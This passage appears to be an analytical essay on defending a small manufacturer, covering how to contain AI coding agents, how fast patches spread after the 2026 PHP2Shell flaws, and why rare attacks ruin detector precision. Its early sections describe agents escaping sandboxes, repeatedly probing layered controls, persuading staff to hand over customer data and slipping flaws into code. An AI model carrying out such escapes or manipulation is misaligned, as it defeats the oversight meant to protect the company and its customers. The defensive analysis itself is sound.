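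The gateway records every request on a separate machine, where the agent's account can't write. Anderson proposed separate records for much the same reason. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, also protects its logs with a hash chain. Each entry $e_i$ gets a fingerprint calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

The function $H$ gives a quite different result if any part of its input changes, so altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint. Someone who controlled the log machine could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the company should keep a copy of the latest one elsewhere.

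If something goes wrong, the IT department revokes the token, deletes the virtual machine and restores the code from a copy that the agent could never change. It should also clear any notes the agent keeps between sessions, because malicious instructions in them would load again at the next start. Stopping a coding agent is safe, but stopping one that controls a process needing constant adjustment may not be, so Shah and colleagues suggest regular drills with the backup that would take over. Recovery can't bring back stolen records, so for this agent the limits on what it can read and send matter more.

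### What layers are worth

Suppose the account's permissions, the virtual machine and the limits on outgoing connections each fail to stop 10% of harmful attempts. The figure is invented, but Anthropic's automatic approval system for Claude Code misses about 17% of the actions it should stop, so it isn't absurdly high. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

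or 0.1%. Now add a 2% chance of one shared cause that defeats all three, such as a stolen administrator's password that controls all their settings. The probability becomes

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.021$$

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. Halving every layer's own failure rate would only bring this down to 2.0%, while halving the chance of the shared cause would bring it down to 1.1%. The valve maker would therefore gain more from giving each layer a different administrator than from buying a better version of each. Using one language model to check another can also create a shared weakness, because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, an attacker can design an input that gets past both.

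These figures are for a single attempt. At 0.1% per independent attempt, an agent would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. Noticing the failures changes this a great deal. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $q$ the chance that staff notice a failed attempt and stop the agent. An agent that keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

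$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

When $p$ is 0.1%, the agent succeeds 0.2% of the time if staff notice half the failures, but 9% of the time if they notice one in a hundred. Logs don't block anything themselves, but they greatly reduce the agent's chance of success if somebody reads them, which is doubtful at a company whose alerts go to a shared inbox.

The calculation also assumes that the agent gets no better at choosing its attempts. A layer that stops 90% of clumsy attempts may stop a much smaller share of attempts by an agent that has studied it.

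### Agents that are good at finding flaws

A sandbox is software, and Claude Mythos Preview has found more than a thousand confirmed serious flaws in software. Agents have already escaped from sandboxes, including OpenAI agents that reached the internet in 2026 through a shared package-download service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that this system broke a known rule, because the service could make outside requests that nothing checked. It concludes that the implementation failed and that the idea of containment is still sound. That is fair, but someone can point to a broken rule after almost any escape, and operators need to know beforehand whether their system follows the rules.

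A better reply is to make the trusted computing base, the part of the system that must not fail, as small as possible. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for another operating system for agents, puts the model and its application code outside this base and examines which remaining components people have to trust. *AgenticOS* assumes that the hardware's isolation works, the kernel (the core of the operating system) is small enough to verify or audit closely, the cryptography holds, and policies and approvals come from a trusted source. Shah and colleagues suggest cutting the model off from everything except one narrow interface, then proving mathematically that the interface's code matches its specification. Such a proof wouldn't cover faulty hardware or a mistake in the specification.

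This kind of containment still requires trusting a few components that people can test, but not a model that nobody fully understands. Defenders can use the best models to search the sandbox for flaws before putting an agent in it. Since they run the sandbox themselves, they can install the fixes without waiting for millions of users to update. Anthropic reports that widely used isolation software held up in its products while components it had built itself failed, so companies should prefer older, well-tested components. But this is one company's experience, mostly with agents that weren't trying hard to escape.

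### What tight limits cost

It would be hard for a model with no network access and one narrow interface to escape, but such a model would also make a poor coding agent because it couldn't download packages or read documentation online. Companies give agents access because it makes them useful, and the amount keeps growing. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. The agent's permissions still limit the harm it can do, but that harm can now include an outage. Such access also goes beyond the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks.

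Strict containment can make an agent more useful in one respect, because the agent can work within its limits without stopping as often for approval, as the fall in Claude Code's approval requests shows. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to favour good control, since poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. That seems right for frequent mistakes that cost the company money, but less convincing for rare disasters or harm to other people. Narayanan and Kapoor also list industries, from mining to meatpacking, that neglected safety until regulators stepped in.

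### Exceptions and persuasion

The valve maker left its firewall unpatched because installing the patch was inconvenient, and it will be tempted to loosen its limits on the agent for the same reason. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's invented scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to avoid friction, and never reviews the permissions. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then approve payments.

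One remedy is a system in which nobody can grant an exception on the spot. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could exempt a command from the limits. Anthropic later took the part that plans and talks to the user out of the virtual machine, because the product became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It says this made little difference to security, since the agent's code still runs inside. Even so, practical problems can lead developers to relax a strict design. The valve maker would probably do better with exceptions that need a second person's approval and expire after a day.

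An agent might also get access just by asking. It could tell the programmer that a bug appears only with real customer data, which is sometimes true. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. They also say some tests of AI persuasion mean little because the subjects lose almost nothing by agreeing. Even if their prediction is right, an agent might still succeed, because criminals already talk help desks into letting them past a second sign-in check, and a programmer who handed over the data would believe that doing so helped the company. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that agents in a UK government test have already created fake human identities for this kind of manipulation.

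A stronger defence is to limit what any one person can give the agent. If the programmer needs a colleague's approval to copy customer data into the sandbox, the agent has to persuade two people, and the colleague can ask why made-up data wouldn't work.

Access limits are much less effective against harm an agent does through its assigned work. A coding agent has to write code, so it could add a flaw to the ordering system that later lets a stranger in, without exceeding its permissions. The engineer poses the same problem because she has to open her own drawings. Tests and human review may catch the flaw, but many of the incorrect patches in DARPA's contest passed every automatic check, even though nobody had designed them to escape notice. The valve maker can limit what the stranger could reach by keeping the ordering system separate from its drawings and payroll. But the ordering system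 still needs customer records, and their safety depends on how carefully someone reviews the agent's code.

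## Can fixes reach machines before attackers do?

Even if the valve maker reviews its agent's code carefully, the ordering system also runs on software that other people wrote. AI may help those people write patches sooner, but attackers can keep using a flaw until an administrator installs the patch.

### Exploitation before the patch

Mandiant's estimate for 2025, a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, seems to settle the matter in the attackers' favour. Kutscher takes it to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". The mean alone doesn't establish that, because a few very early attacks can drag it down. Suppose attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth flaw 115 days before it. The mean is

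$$\frac{9 \times 5 - 115}{10} = -7$$

although nine of the ten patches came out first.

The mean also covers only flaws that somebody exploited, so it doesn't predict what will happen to the next flaw a researcher reports. It weights every flaw equally, so a zero-day that a spy uses against three ministries counts as much as a flaw that a gang uses to break into ten thousand shops. The valve maker needs to know when attackers will reach its own firewall, which for most companies is well after the first attack anywhere.

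Still, the mean can be negative only if attackers exploited some flaws before a patch existed, and no administrator could have patched those flaws in time. Attackers probably got ahead on these flaws before they had much help from AI, since Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

*AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026) reports that Microsoft's 2026 *Digital Defense Report* puts the median time from discovering a flaw to weaponising it (building a working exploit) at under 24 hours. The figure is best treated as unconfirmed, because Microsoft's own list of ten takeaways from the report includes the claim that AI is shortening attack timelines but not this number. Blake also calls it the time to "active exploitation", which is a different event, since a researcher can build an exploit to prove that a flaw is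 real without attacking anyone. Under either description, the time is measured from the flaw's discovery rather than the patch's release, so the figure can't be compared with Mandiant's.

### What faster patching can reduce

Suppose 1,000 servers share a flaw, and administrators patch half of the remaining unpatched servers every $h$ days. After $t$ days, $1000 \times 2^{-t/h}$ servers are still unpatched. Each day that one server stays unpatched while attackers are using the flaw counts as one machine-day of exposure. If exploitation starts $s$ days after the patch's release, the total is

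$$E = \int_s^\infty 1000 \times 2^{-t/h}\,dt = 1000 \times \frac{h}{\ln 2} \times 2^{-s/h}$$

If exploitation starts $b$ days before release, all 1,000 servers are exposed for those $b$ days, and the total is

$$E = 1000 \left(b + \frac{h}{\ln 2}\right)$$

| Time to patch half the remaining servers | Exploitation starts 1 day after release | Exploitation starts 7 days before release |
|---|---|---|
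| 10 days | 13,500 machine-days | 21,400 machine-days |
| 2 days | 2,040 | 9,900 |
| 6 hours | about 20 | 7,400 |

If attackers start a day after a patch is released, cutting the patching half-life from ten days to two removes 85% of the exposure. If they start a week before the release, the same cut removes 54%, because 7,000 machine-days of exposure build up before there is anything to install. Even a six-hour half-life would not reduce those 7,000 machine-days.

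Machine-days measure exposure, not break-ins. Before a patch comes out, usually only a few attackers know about the flaw, and they tend to save it for valuable targets. Afterwards, anyone can compare the old code with the new to see what changed. For a company like the valve maker, a day of exposure after release is therefore probably more dangerous than a day before it, and quick patching is worth more than the right-hand column suggests. A foreign ministry, as a valuable target, has more reason to worry about the 7,000.

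### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers patched two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in.

A human developer found the first signs of one of them two years earlier, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Each request to a PHP server has a memory limit. If a request hit the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-built internal data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupted its memory. In 2024 nobody could find a practical way to attack this. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking older programs, creating new ways to crash a server or requiring changes to many add-ons. The team worked by consensus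 and couldn't choose, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, which funds work on the language, calls the delay "a structural failure".

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted security models. Twelve days later Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and on 24 August Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported more ways to exploit it. Rescorla's argument for leaving flaws alone depended on others rarely rediscovering them. In this case three organisations reported the same flaw within two weeks, although Calif and OpenAI were part of the same programme.

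*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The known evidence supports this, since the first recorded attack attempt came 67 days after Calif's report. But a person had already found the cause of one flaw, and AI mainly helped by proving that the flaw was dangerous, which made fixing it the Foundation's top priority.

The fix still took 71 days, nearly six times as long as the audit took to produce a working attack. Several people worked on it full time, and by the end they were working around the clock and through weekends. They also had other reports to deal with. Between July and mid-October the security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort these reports, but a person works on every patch, and Glasswing's backlog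 has much the same cause.

#### The leak and the release

*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that everyone involved tried to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready, because current models can write exploits quickly. The plan made an exception for the largest web hosts, which would get the fixes before the public release, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026).

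Sharing fixes early is one way to reduce the 7,000 machine-days of exposure that ordinary patching can't. If hosting companies running half of the 1,000 servers had installed the fix before exploitation began, they would have halved the exposure. But each company that receives a fix early could also leak the details.

On 17 October, four days before the patch, a decoy server that Amazon runs to study attackers recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP2Shell flaw. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of it. The attacker may have stolen the details or found the flaw independently.

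Then, at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, and a user on the forum Hacker News posted some information about them. Eleven hours later, Amazon's decoys began receiving more exploit attempts, and differences between the attempts suggested several attackers. The leak may have given these attackers enough information to make the attempts, but Amazon couldn't tell whether they would have succeeded against real servers.

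PHP brought the release forward, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). The Foundation says the leak came two days before the target date, which implies a target of 22 October, but Poireault gives the 21st. The patches came out at 13:40 UTC on 21 October, and a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

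Poireault names the University of Vienna, the Netherlands' national cyber security centre and several French public bodies among the many organisations that had already taken their websites offline. These shutdowns were precautions and not signs of a break-in. Attackers cannot reach an offline site, so an owner who took one down on the 20th and patched it on the 21st avoided the most dangerous hours but lost about a day's service.

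Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, said the company saw thousands of exploit attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours; the count later reached the millions. Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks, and an attempt takes almost no effort to send, so these numbers are better evidence of how fast attackers moved than of how often they succeeded.

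#### What the attackers achieved

The first solid evidence of a successful attack came on 24 October, when Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity published records of attackers gaining control of decoy servers he had deliberately left unpatched. SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* that Karimi recorded 35 break-ins and stressed that he had set up the decoys to be easy targets. The time to exploit for PHP2Shell is therefore minus four days if an attempt counts, or plus three days if only a proven success does. An average over many flaws depends heavily on such choices about what to count.

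As of 26 October, no one had publicly reported a successful PHP2Shell attack on a real organisation. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency, but withdrew the claim two days later because it couldn't confirm how the intruders had got in. Researchers in Delft counted more than 50,000 exploit requests from over 600 addresses, 171 of which sent malicious code rather than just probing.

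Two days later Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls in four countries and had reached a network linked to the US government. The Palo Alto retraction is a reason to be cautious about early attributions like this. If Corvin is right, PHP2Shell had victims within a week of the patch, but on nothing like the scale many had feared. On 30 October, Whittaker still thought the world had largely avoided mass break-ins.

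In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. Whittaker credits the early fixes for large hosts and also luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Luck probably mattered more for servers outside those hosts, because most were still unpatched when the attacks began. Wiz had warned that AI removes the difficulty of adapting an exploit to each version of PHP, but by late October attackers had not managed to exploit the flaws reliably across many servers.

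The emergency response was still defensible. On 20 October website owners couldn't know how hard the exploit would be to reproduce, and better exploits already existed. The security firm Trail of Bits has an unreleased one that its chief executive says works on ordinary production servers. Going offline for a day was reasonable for a site holding sensitive records, but less clearly so for one that could be restored from a backup in an hour.

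The October patches also left PHP vulnerable. Two days after their release, somebody disclosed another PHP flaw that could let attackers run code, and PHP was still preparing the fix on 19 November, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). For nearly four weeks, the flaw was public and had no official patch. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a flaw that reopened the route the October patches had closed.

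### How slowly patches spread

Within 12 hours of PHP releasing the patch, administrators had applied it to 199,000 of roughly 156 million installations, or 0.13%. The count comes from Qualys, which sells software for finding unpatched machines, and is reported in *Reputation Radar #17* (2026), a blog post by the security-data seller Reput.io. If the same fraction of the remaining installations were patched every 12 hours, patching half of them would take about 270 days. The real pace must have risen once more administrators heard the news, so this calculation only shows how much slower the first 12 hours were than a two-day half-life would require.

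Such counts can also be wrong. According to *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026), a fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, still reports its PHP version as 8.3.6. The official fixed release is 8.3.36, so a scanner that relies on version numbers would count this server as vulnerable.

Some servers will never get an official patch. The flaws go back to PHP 5.4, but PHP supports only version 8.2 and later, so anyone running 8.1 or older has to upgrade, which can break the website. If 100 of the 1,000 servers in the model stay unpatched for a year, they alone add 36,500 machine-days, more than any total in the table.

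The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tries to speed up patching of government computers by keeping a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using and giving federal agencies a deadline for dealing with each one. It added the two PHP flaws on 26 October and gave agencies three days. An agency that just met the deadline would have patched eight days after release and twelve days after Amazon saw the first attempt. The catalogue is useful for deciding what to patch first, but a company that waits for a listing will start patching only after attackers have begun exploiting the flaw.

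Small firms seem to patch much more slowly. In Sophos's cases, the median gap between a patch or warning and the attack was 322 days. If attackers tried each flaw at a steady rate, half of the break-ins would happen within one half-life after the patch's release, so the half-life for companies like these would be about 322 days. With that half-life, the model gives about 465,000 machine-days after release, and the 7,000 before release would be only 1.5% of the total.

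The steady rate is a crude assumption, but the difference is so large that the conclusion would hold even with much better patching. For a company like the valve maker, most of the danger from known flaws comes long after the patch is released, so an administrator has plenty of time to install it first. Mandiant's negative average doesn't justify leaving a months-old patch uninstalled.

### The most that patching could prevent

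Of the 2025 intrusions Mandiant investigated where the entry route was known, 32% began with an exploit. The next most common routes in Kutscher's figures were voice phishing at 11%, access left by an earlier intruder at 10%, and email phishing at 6%. If every patch reached every machine instantly, most of these intrusions would still have happened.

The ceiling could be somewhat higher than 32%, because some of the earlier intruders had presumably used an exploit. This matters most for ransomware, where attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 30% of cases, twice the share in 2024. The ceiling may be lower for small firms, since Sophos traced only 16% of its cases to exploited flaws.

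The model gives a rough estimate of how much of the 32% could be prevented. If break-ins are proportional to machine-days and all exploited flaws behave alike, cutting the half-life from ten days to two would prevent about 27% of all intrusions when exploitation starts a day after release, and about 17% when it starts a week before. Both figures are probably too high, because some attackers who found the firewall patched would try another way in, such as phoning the help desk. Preventing a sixth of all intrusions would still be well worth the work, which is mostly installing updates.

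### Automatic updates, safer languages and fewer exposed machines

People who favour fixing flaws first can reply that these numbers describe a race nobody has to run on the attackers' terms.

Automatic updates remove the wait for an administrator. In the model, shortening the half-life of unpatched machines from two days to six hours cuts exposure from 2,040 machine-days to about 20 when exploitation starts a day after release. The valve maker's firewall could have installed its patch months earlier, at three in the morning, when hardly anyone needed remote access. The main risk is that a faulty update breaks every machine at once. Updating a few machines first and waiting some hours before updating the rest reduces that risk, but leaves the remaining machines exposed during the wait. Automatic updates also don't help when no patch exists, as with PHP 8.1 or in the weeks before a disclosed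 flaw is fixed.

Safer programming languages could prevent some flaws from arising. Both PHP2Shell flaws involve PHP misusing its own memory, which is possible because its core is written in C, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. Languages such as Rust check most of this automatically. Preventing a flaw avoids exposure both before and after a patch, so this is the most complete answer to zero-days, but it is also the slowest. The PHP team spent months unable to agree on one repair because so many add-ons depended on the existing behaviour, and rewriting the core would raise that problem many times over. AI can now do more of the rewriting, but someone still has to check that old websites work. A safer language also doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic.

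Removing services from the internet works sooner than patching, because an attacker can't send a malicious request to a machine they can't reach, whether or not a patch exists. If half of the 1,000 servers don't need to be reachable, disconnecting them cuts exposure from 21,400 machine-days to 10,700, assuming a ten-day half-life for patching. That is nearly as good as patching five times as fast, and it also halves the exposure before a patch exists, which faster patching can't reduce.

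This matters especially for forgotten devices. The security writer Adrian Sanabria notes that PHP also runs inside old home routers, storage devices and company appliances, many of which their owners would never think to patch. He considers these low-risk as long as untrusted networks can't reach them, and advises patching public websites first. Disconnecting such a device from the internet gives its owner more time to patch it, but the patch is still needed because an intruder already inside the company could reach the device.

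Microsoft recommends that security teams report how much exposure they have removed instead of how many patches they have installed. By that measure, the valve maker's administrators should first look for machines that don't need to face the internet. The firewall has to face it because staff connect through it from home, so it should be the first machine to update automatically.

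## Can a learned detector be accurate enough to act on?

Updating the firewall and disconnecting spare machines won't stop an intruder who has the purchasing clerk's password. To catch that intruder, the valve maker needs a detector and someone willing to act on its alarms. How much to trust an alarm depends on the detector's quality, but even more on how rare attacks are.

### How rare attacks spoil good detectors

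Three numbers determine a detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are true. Recall $r$ is the share of malicious events it flags, the false alarm rate $f$ is the share of harmless events it flags, and the base rate $b$ is the share of all events that are malicious. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

Version 4.2 of the CERT data, the simulated company logs behind much insider research, contains 32,770,222 activities. Song and Zheng count 7,316 of these as malicious. Suppose a detector has a recall of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%, which sounds excellent. It would flag about 7,240 malicious activities and 327,600 harmless ones:

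$$\text{precision} \approx \frac{7{,}240}{7{,}240 + 327{,}600} \approx 2.2\%$$

About 45 of every 46 alarms would be false. Over the roughly 500 days the logs cover, staff would get about 655 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 14 full-time staff in a company of 1,000.

Writing the same rule as odds makes it easier to see what would help:

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{r}{f} \approx \frac{1}{4{,}478}\times 99 \approx \frac{1}{45}$$

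Recall is already 99%, so raising it would barely improve precision. Cutting the false alarm rate by 90% would raise precision from 2.2% to 18%. True and false alarms would be equal in number if the rate fell to about 0.022%, or one false alarm per 4,500 harmless activities.

Axelsson applied this argument to intruders in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), and expanded it a year later in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is to judge a detector by its recall and false alarm rate without considering how rare attacks are. Axelsson imagined a network with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day and faces two attempted intrusions, each leaving about ten records. Counting ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them malicious. With perfect recall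 and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, two thirds of the alarms would be true. With one false alarm per 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, and 2% of the alarms would be true.

Axelsson compared this requirement with the few test results available. The anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. A few other systems came close to meeting the requirement, though Axelsson suspected that one of the tests had been too easy because its harmless traffic hardly changed between training and testing. He didn't claim to have proved that detection can't work, and wrote that such a proof would take as much further work as showing that it can.

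### Scoring people and incidents

The base rate depends on what the detector scores. In the CERT data, only one activity in 4,479 is malicious, but 70 of the 1,000 employees are. A detector that scored whole employees with 99% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would correctly flag 69 employees and wrongly flag 9, for a precision of 88%. In version 6.2 of the data, where 5 of 4,000 employees are malicious, the same rates would produce 5 correct flags and 40 wrong ones, for a precision of 11%.

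But if a single alarm were enough to accuse someone, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of activities would lead the company to accuse all its employees. Each employee generates about 32,800 activities over the 500 days, so an honest one would set off about 328 false alarms.

Counting each employee's alarms works better than judging alarms one at a time, since a single alarm is nearly worthless as evidence. A malicious employee carries out about 105 malicious activities on average and would set off about 430 alarms, compared with about 328 for an honest employee. If everyone were equally active and false alarms were independent, an honest employee's count would rarely differ from 328 by more than 54. A threshold of 380 would then separate the two groups almost perfectly.

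In practice, false alarms aren't independent, because some people do unusual work every day. An administrator whose harmless activities trigger alarms 1.5% of the time would set off about 490 alarms, more than the average thief. Personal and peer-group baselines help correct for this.

Detection also depends on how quickly the thief acts. An honest employee sets off about five false alarms a week, so 105 malicious activities in one week would be obvious. Spread evenly over 500 days, they would add only one or two alarms a week, which nobody would notice. Counting alarms over the whole period would still catch the slow thief, but perhaps long after the drawings were stolen.

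Defenders can also wait for a second signal before acting, though this gives the intruder more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that responding to every signal is costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. In the CERT example, requiring two independent signals instead of one would raise precision from 2.2% to about 69% if each signal were 99 times as common in malicious activity as in harmless activity.

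### Why good test scores mislead

Accuracy, the share of all events classified correctly, is nearly meaningless when attacks are rare. A program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.98% of the CERT activities correctly. The detector above finds nearly every malicious activity but would look worse, because it would classify 99.0% correctly.

Better measures don't help if the test is faulty. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common errors. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third person helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the errors. In 90% of them, the data didn't properly represent the real problem, at least in part. Some form of data snooping affected 73%, meaning that the detector benefited from information it wouldn't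 have in use, as when it trains on March's attacks and is tested on February's. Other errors included wrong labels, unsuitable measures, missing comparisons with simpler methods and ignoring the base rate.

These errors reflect poor judgement more than dishonesty, and many researchers accept the criticism. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 authors, and 49 replied. All 49 agreed that their paper might suffer from at least one of the ten errors, and about three quarters thought that security papers frequently ignore the base rate.

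Arp and colleagues also measured how much such errors matter. In one experiment, they trained a detector of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. It found 96.4% of the malicious apps. When all the apps came from Google's store, it found 84.6%, though its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The web address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned where an app came from instead of what it did.

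In another experiment, Arp and colleagues tested Kitsune, a network detector that uses 13 autoencoders and 115 features, on its creators' own recording of the Mirai malware spreading among household devices. They compared it with a rule that only counted packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and raised an alarm when a ten-second count was unusually high or low. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The attack in this recording was so obvious that counting packets was enough. Because the simple rule did better, this test gives no reason to prefer Kitsune, though the researchers don't suggest that packet counting would catch Mirai on a real network or that Kitsune can't catch subtler attacks.

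Their work builds on a 2010 critique by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, which identified a "semantic gap" in anomaly detection. The detector reports that traffic is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. Real traffic also varies so much that a threshold chosen on test data may behave quite differently on a live network. Data snooping is still a problem too, and Moon and colleagues found it in several graph-based detectors.

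#### Faults in a popular dataset

CICIDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, is one of the most widely used datasets for testing network detectors. It contains 40 hours of simulated office traffic and attacks, recorded over five days. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen went back to the raw recordings and checked how the institute had turned them into labelled examples.

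Researchers found a mistake in the software that split the dataset's traffic into connections. A connection normally ends when both sides have signalled that they have finished sending. The software ended each connection at the first signal and recorded the leftover packets as a separate connection. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset, and each carried the label of the connection it came from, so some were labelled as attacks although nothing malicious happened in them.

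The institute also labelled a connection as an attack if it ran between an attacker and a victim during a certain period, without checking what it contained. In the botnet attack, infected machines tried to contact the computer controlling them, which rejected two thirds of their attempts. The institute still labelled these empty connections as botnet traffic. One of the attack tools was also out of date and sent requests for the victim's server to close each connection, although the attack depended on keeping connections open. Its failed attacks made up about 41% of all attack records.

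Engelen and colleagues trained the same kind of detector, a random forest, on the original and corrected data. On the original data it found only 45% of the botnet connections and had learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet traffic. On the corrected data it found 99%. Overall accuracy was 0.99 both times. Botnet traffic was less than 0.1% of the original records, so missing more than half of it lowered accuracy by only about 0.04 percentage points. The faults in the original data made the detector look worse than it was, so correcting a dataset doesn't always lower the scores.

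*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports more faults: duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order and unlabelled attacks. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) adds inconsistent timestamps, and notes similar complaints about the institute's 2018 successor. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) studied the errors in both datasets in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* and released improved versions. Scores on the original data are therefore hard to compare with scores on the improved versions, even when papers use the same name for the dataset.

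#### Attacks the detector has never seen

Correct labels don't remove the main weakness. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained four detectors on the improved CICIDS2017 data: two that combine many decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks. Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless traffic, then measured how many attacks it found. In a second test, Zaro left each of six attack families, such as password guessing or port scanning, out of the training data in turn.

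| Detector | Known attacks found | Unseen families found, on average | False alarm rate on later traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 76.2% | 1.6% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 40.2% | 1.4% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 25.8% | 1.6% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 22.8% | not tested |

The detectors' results in the first column are too similar to choose between them, but on unseen families the best detector found more than three times as many attacks as the worst. Training two anomaly detectors only on harmless traffic didn't solve this problem. An unseen family in a laboratory is only a substitute for a new attack on a real network, which could be easier or harder to spot. Still, these results are evidence against assuming that a detector that recognises old attacks will recognise new ones.

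The near-perfect scores on known attacks also depend on how common attacks were in the test data. All four detectors had F1 scores of about 0.99, but about 27% of the test records were attacks. If attacks were as rare as in the CERT logs, and recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same, the detectors' precision would be about 2.2%.

The last column shows results from a fairer split of the data, in which the detectors trained on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and were tested on the latest 30%. Zaro had first divided the connections at random, so parts of one attack could end up in both the training and test data. With the split by time, false alarms rose by roughly half, although the whole recording lasted only five days.

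### When staff stop believing alarms

Low precision also changes how people treat true alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he turned to research on power stations, paper mills and large ships. It suggested that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. He expected that nobody would care about an alarm at a precision of 2%.

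Attackers can take advantage of this. Axelsson mentions old advice that burglars should defeat an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. Similarly, an intruder who knows that the valve maker gets sixty alerts a night has less reason to fear setting off another.

Real alert queues can be nearly as noisy as the one in the CERT calculation. The Hacker News reported that 94.1% of AI-related alerts were noise, which means an analyst has to check about 17 to find one that matters. In a queue like that, the valve maker's administrator would usually have been right to close the alert.

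How much precision is enough depends on what someone does with the alarm. Let $c$ be the cost of acting on a false alarm and $d$ the damage that acting on a true one would prevent. Acting is worthwhile on average when

$$\text{precision} > \frac{c}{c+d}$$

Suppose an intrusion at the valve maker would cost $500,000. Phoning the purchasing clerk to ask whether she is signing in from abroad costs perhaps $20 of staff time, so it is worthwhile at any precision above 0.004%. Shutting down the ordering system costs $50,000 in lost orders, so it is worthwhile only at a precision of at least 9%. An alarm with a 2.2% chance of being true therefore justifies the phone call but not the shutdown.

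The formula treats each alarm separately, though, and four people can't make 655 phone calls a day. They have to choose which alarms to check, so the detector has to rank its alarms well. If they can check ten a day, they need high precision among the ten highest-scoring alarms. That precision could be much higher than 2.2%, or no higher if the detector gives its highest scores to harmless oddities such as the accountants' year-end work.

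A company can also make better use of its staff's time by monitoring fewer accounts and machines. If the valve maker applies its detector only to administrator accounts and the server that holds the drawings, it will get fewer false alarms. A larger share of the events it checks may also be malicious, because intruders tend to target those accounts and that server. But nobody will be watching the company's other accounts and machines.

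### Changing habits and intruders who adapt

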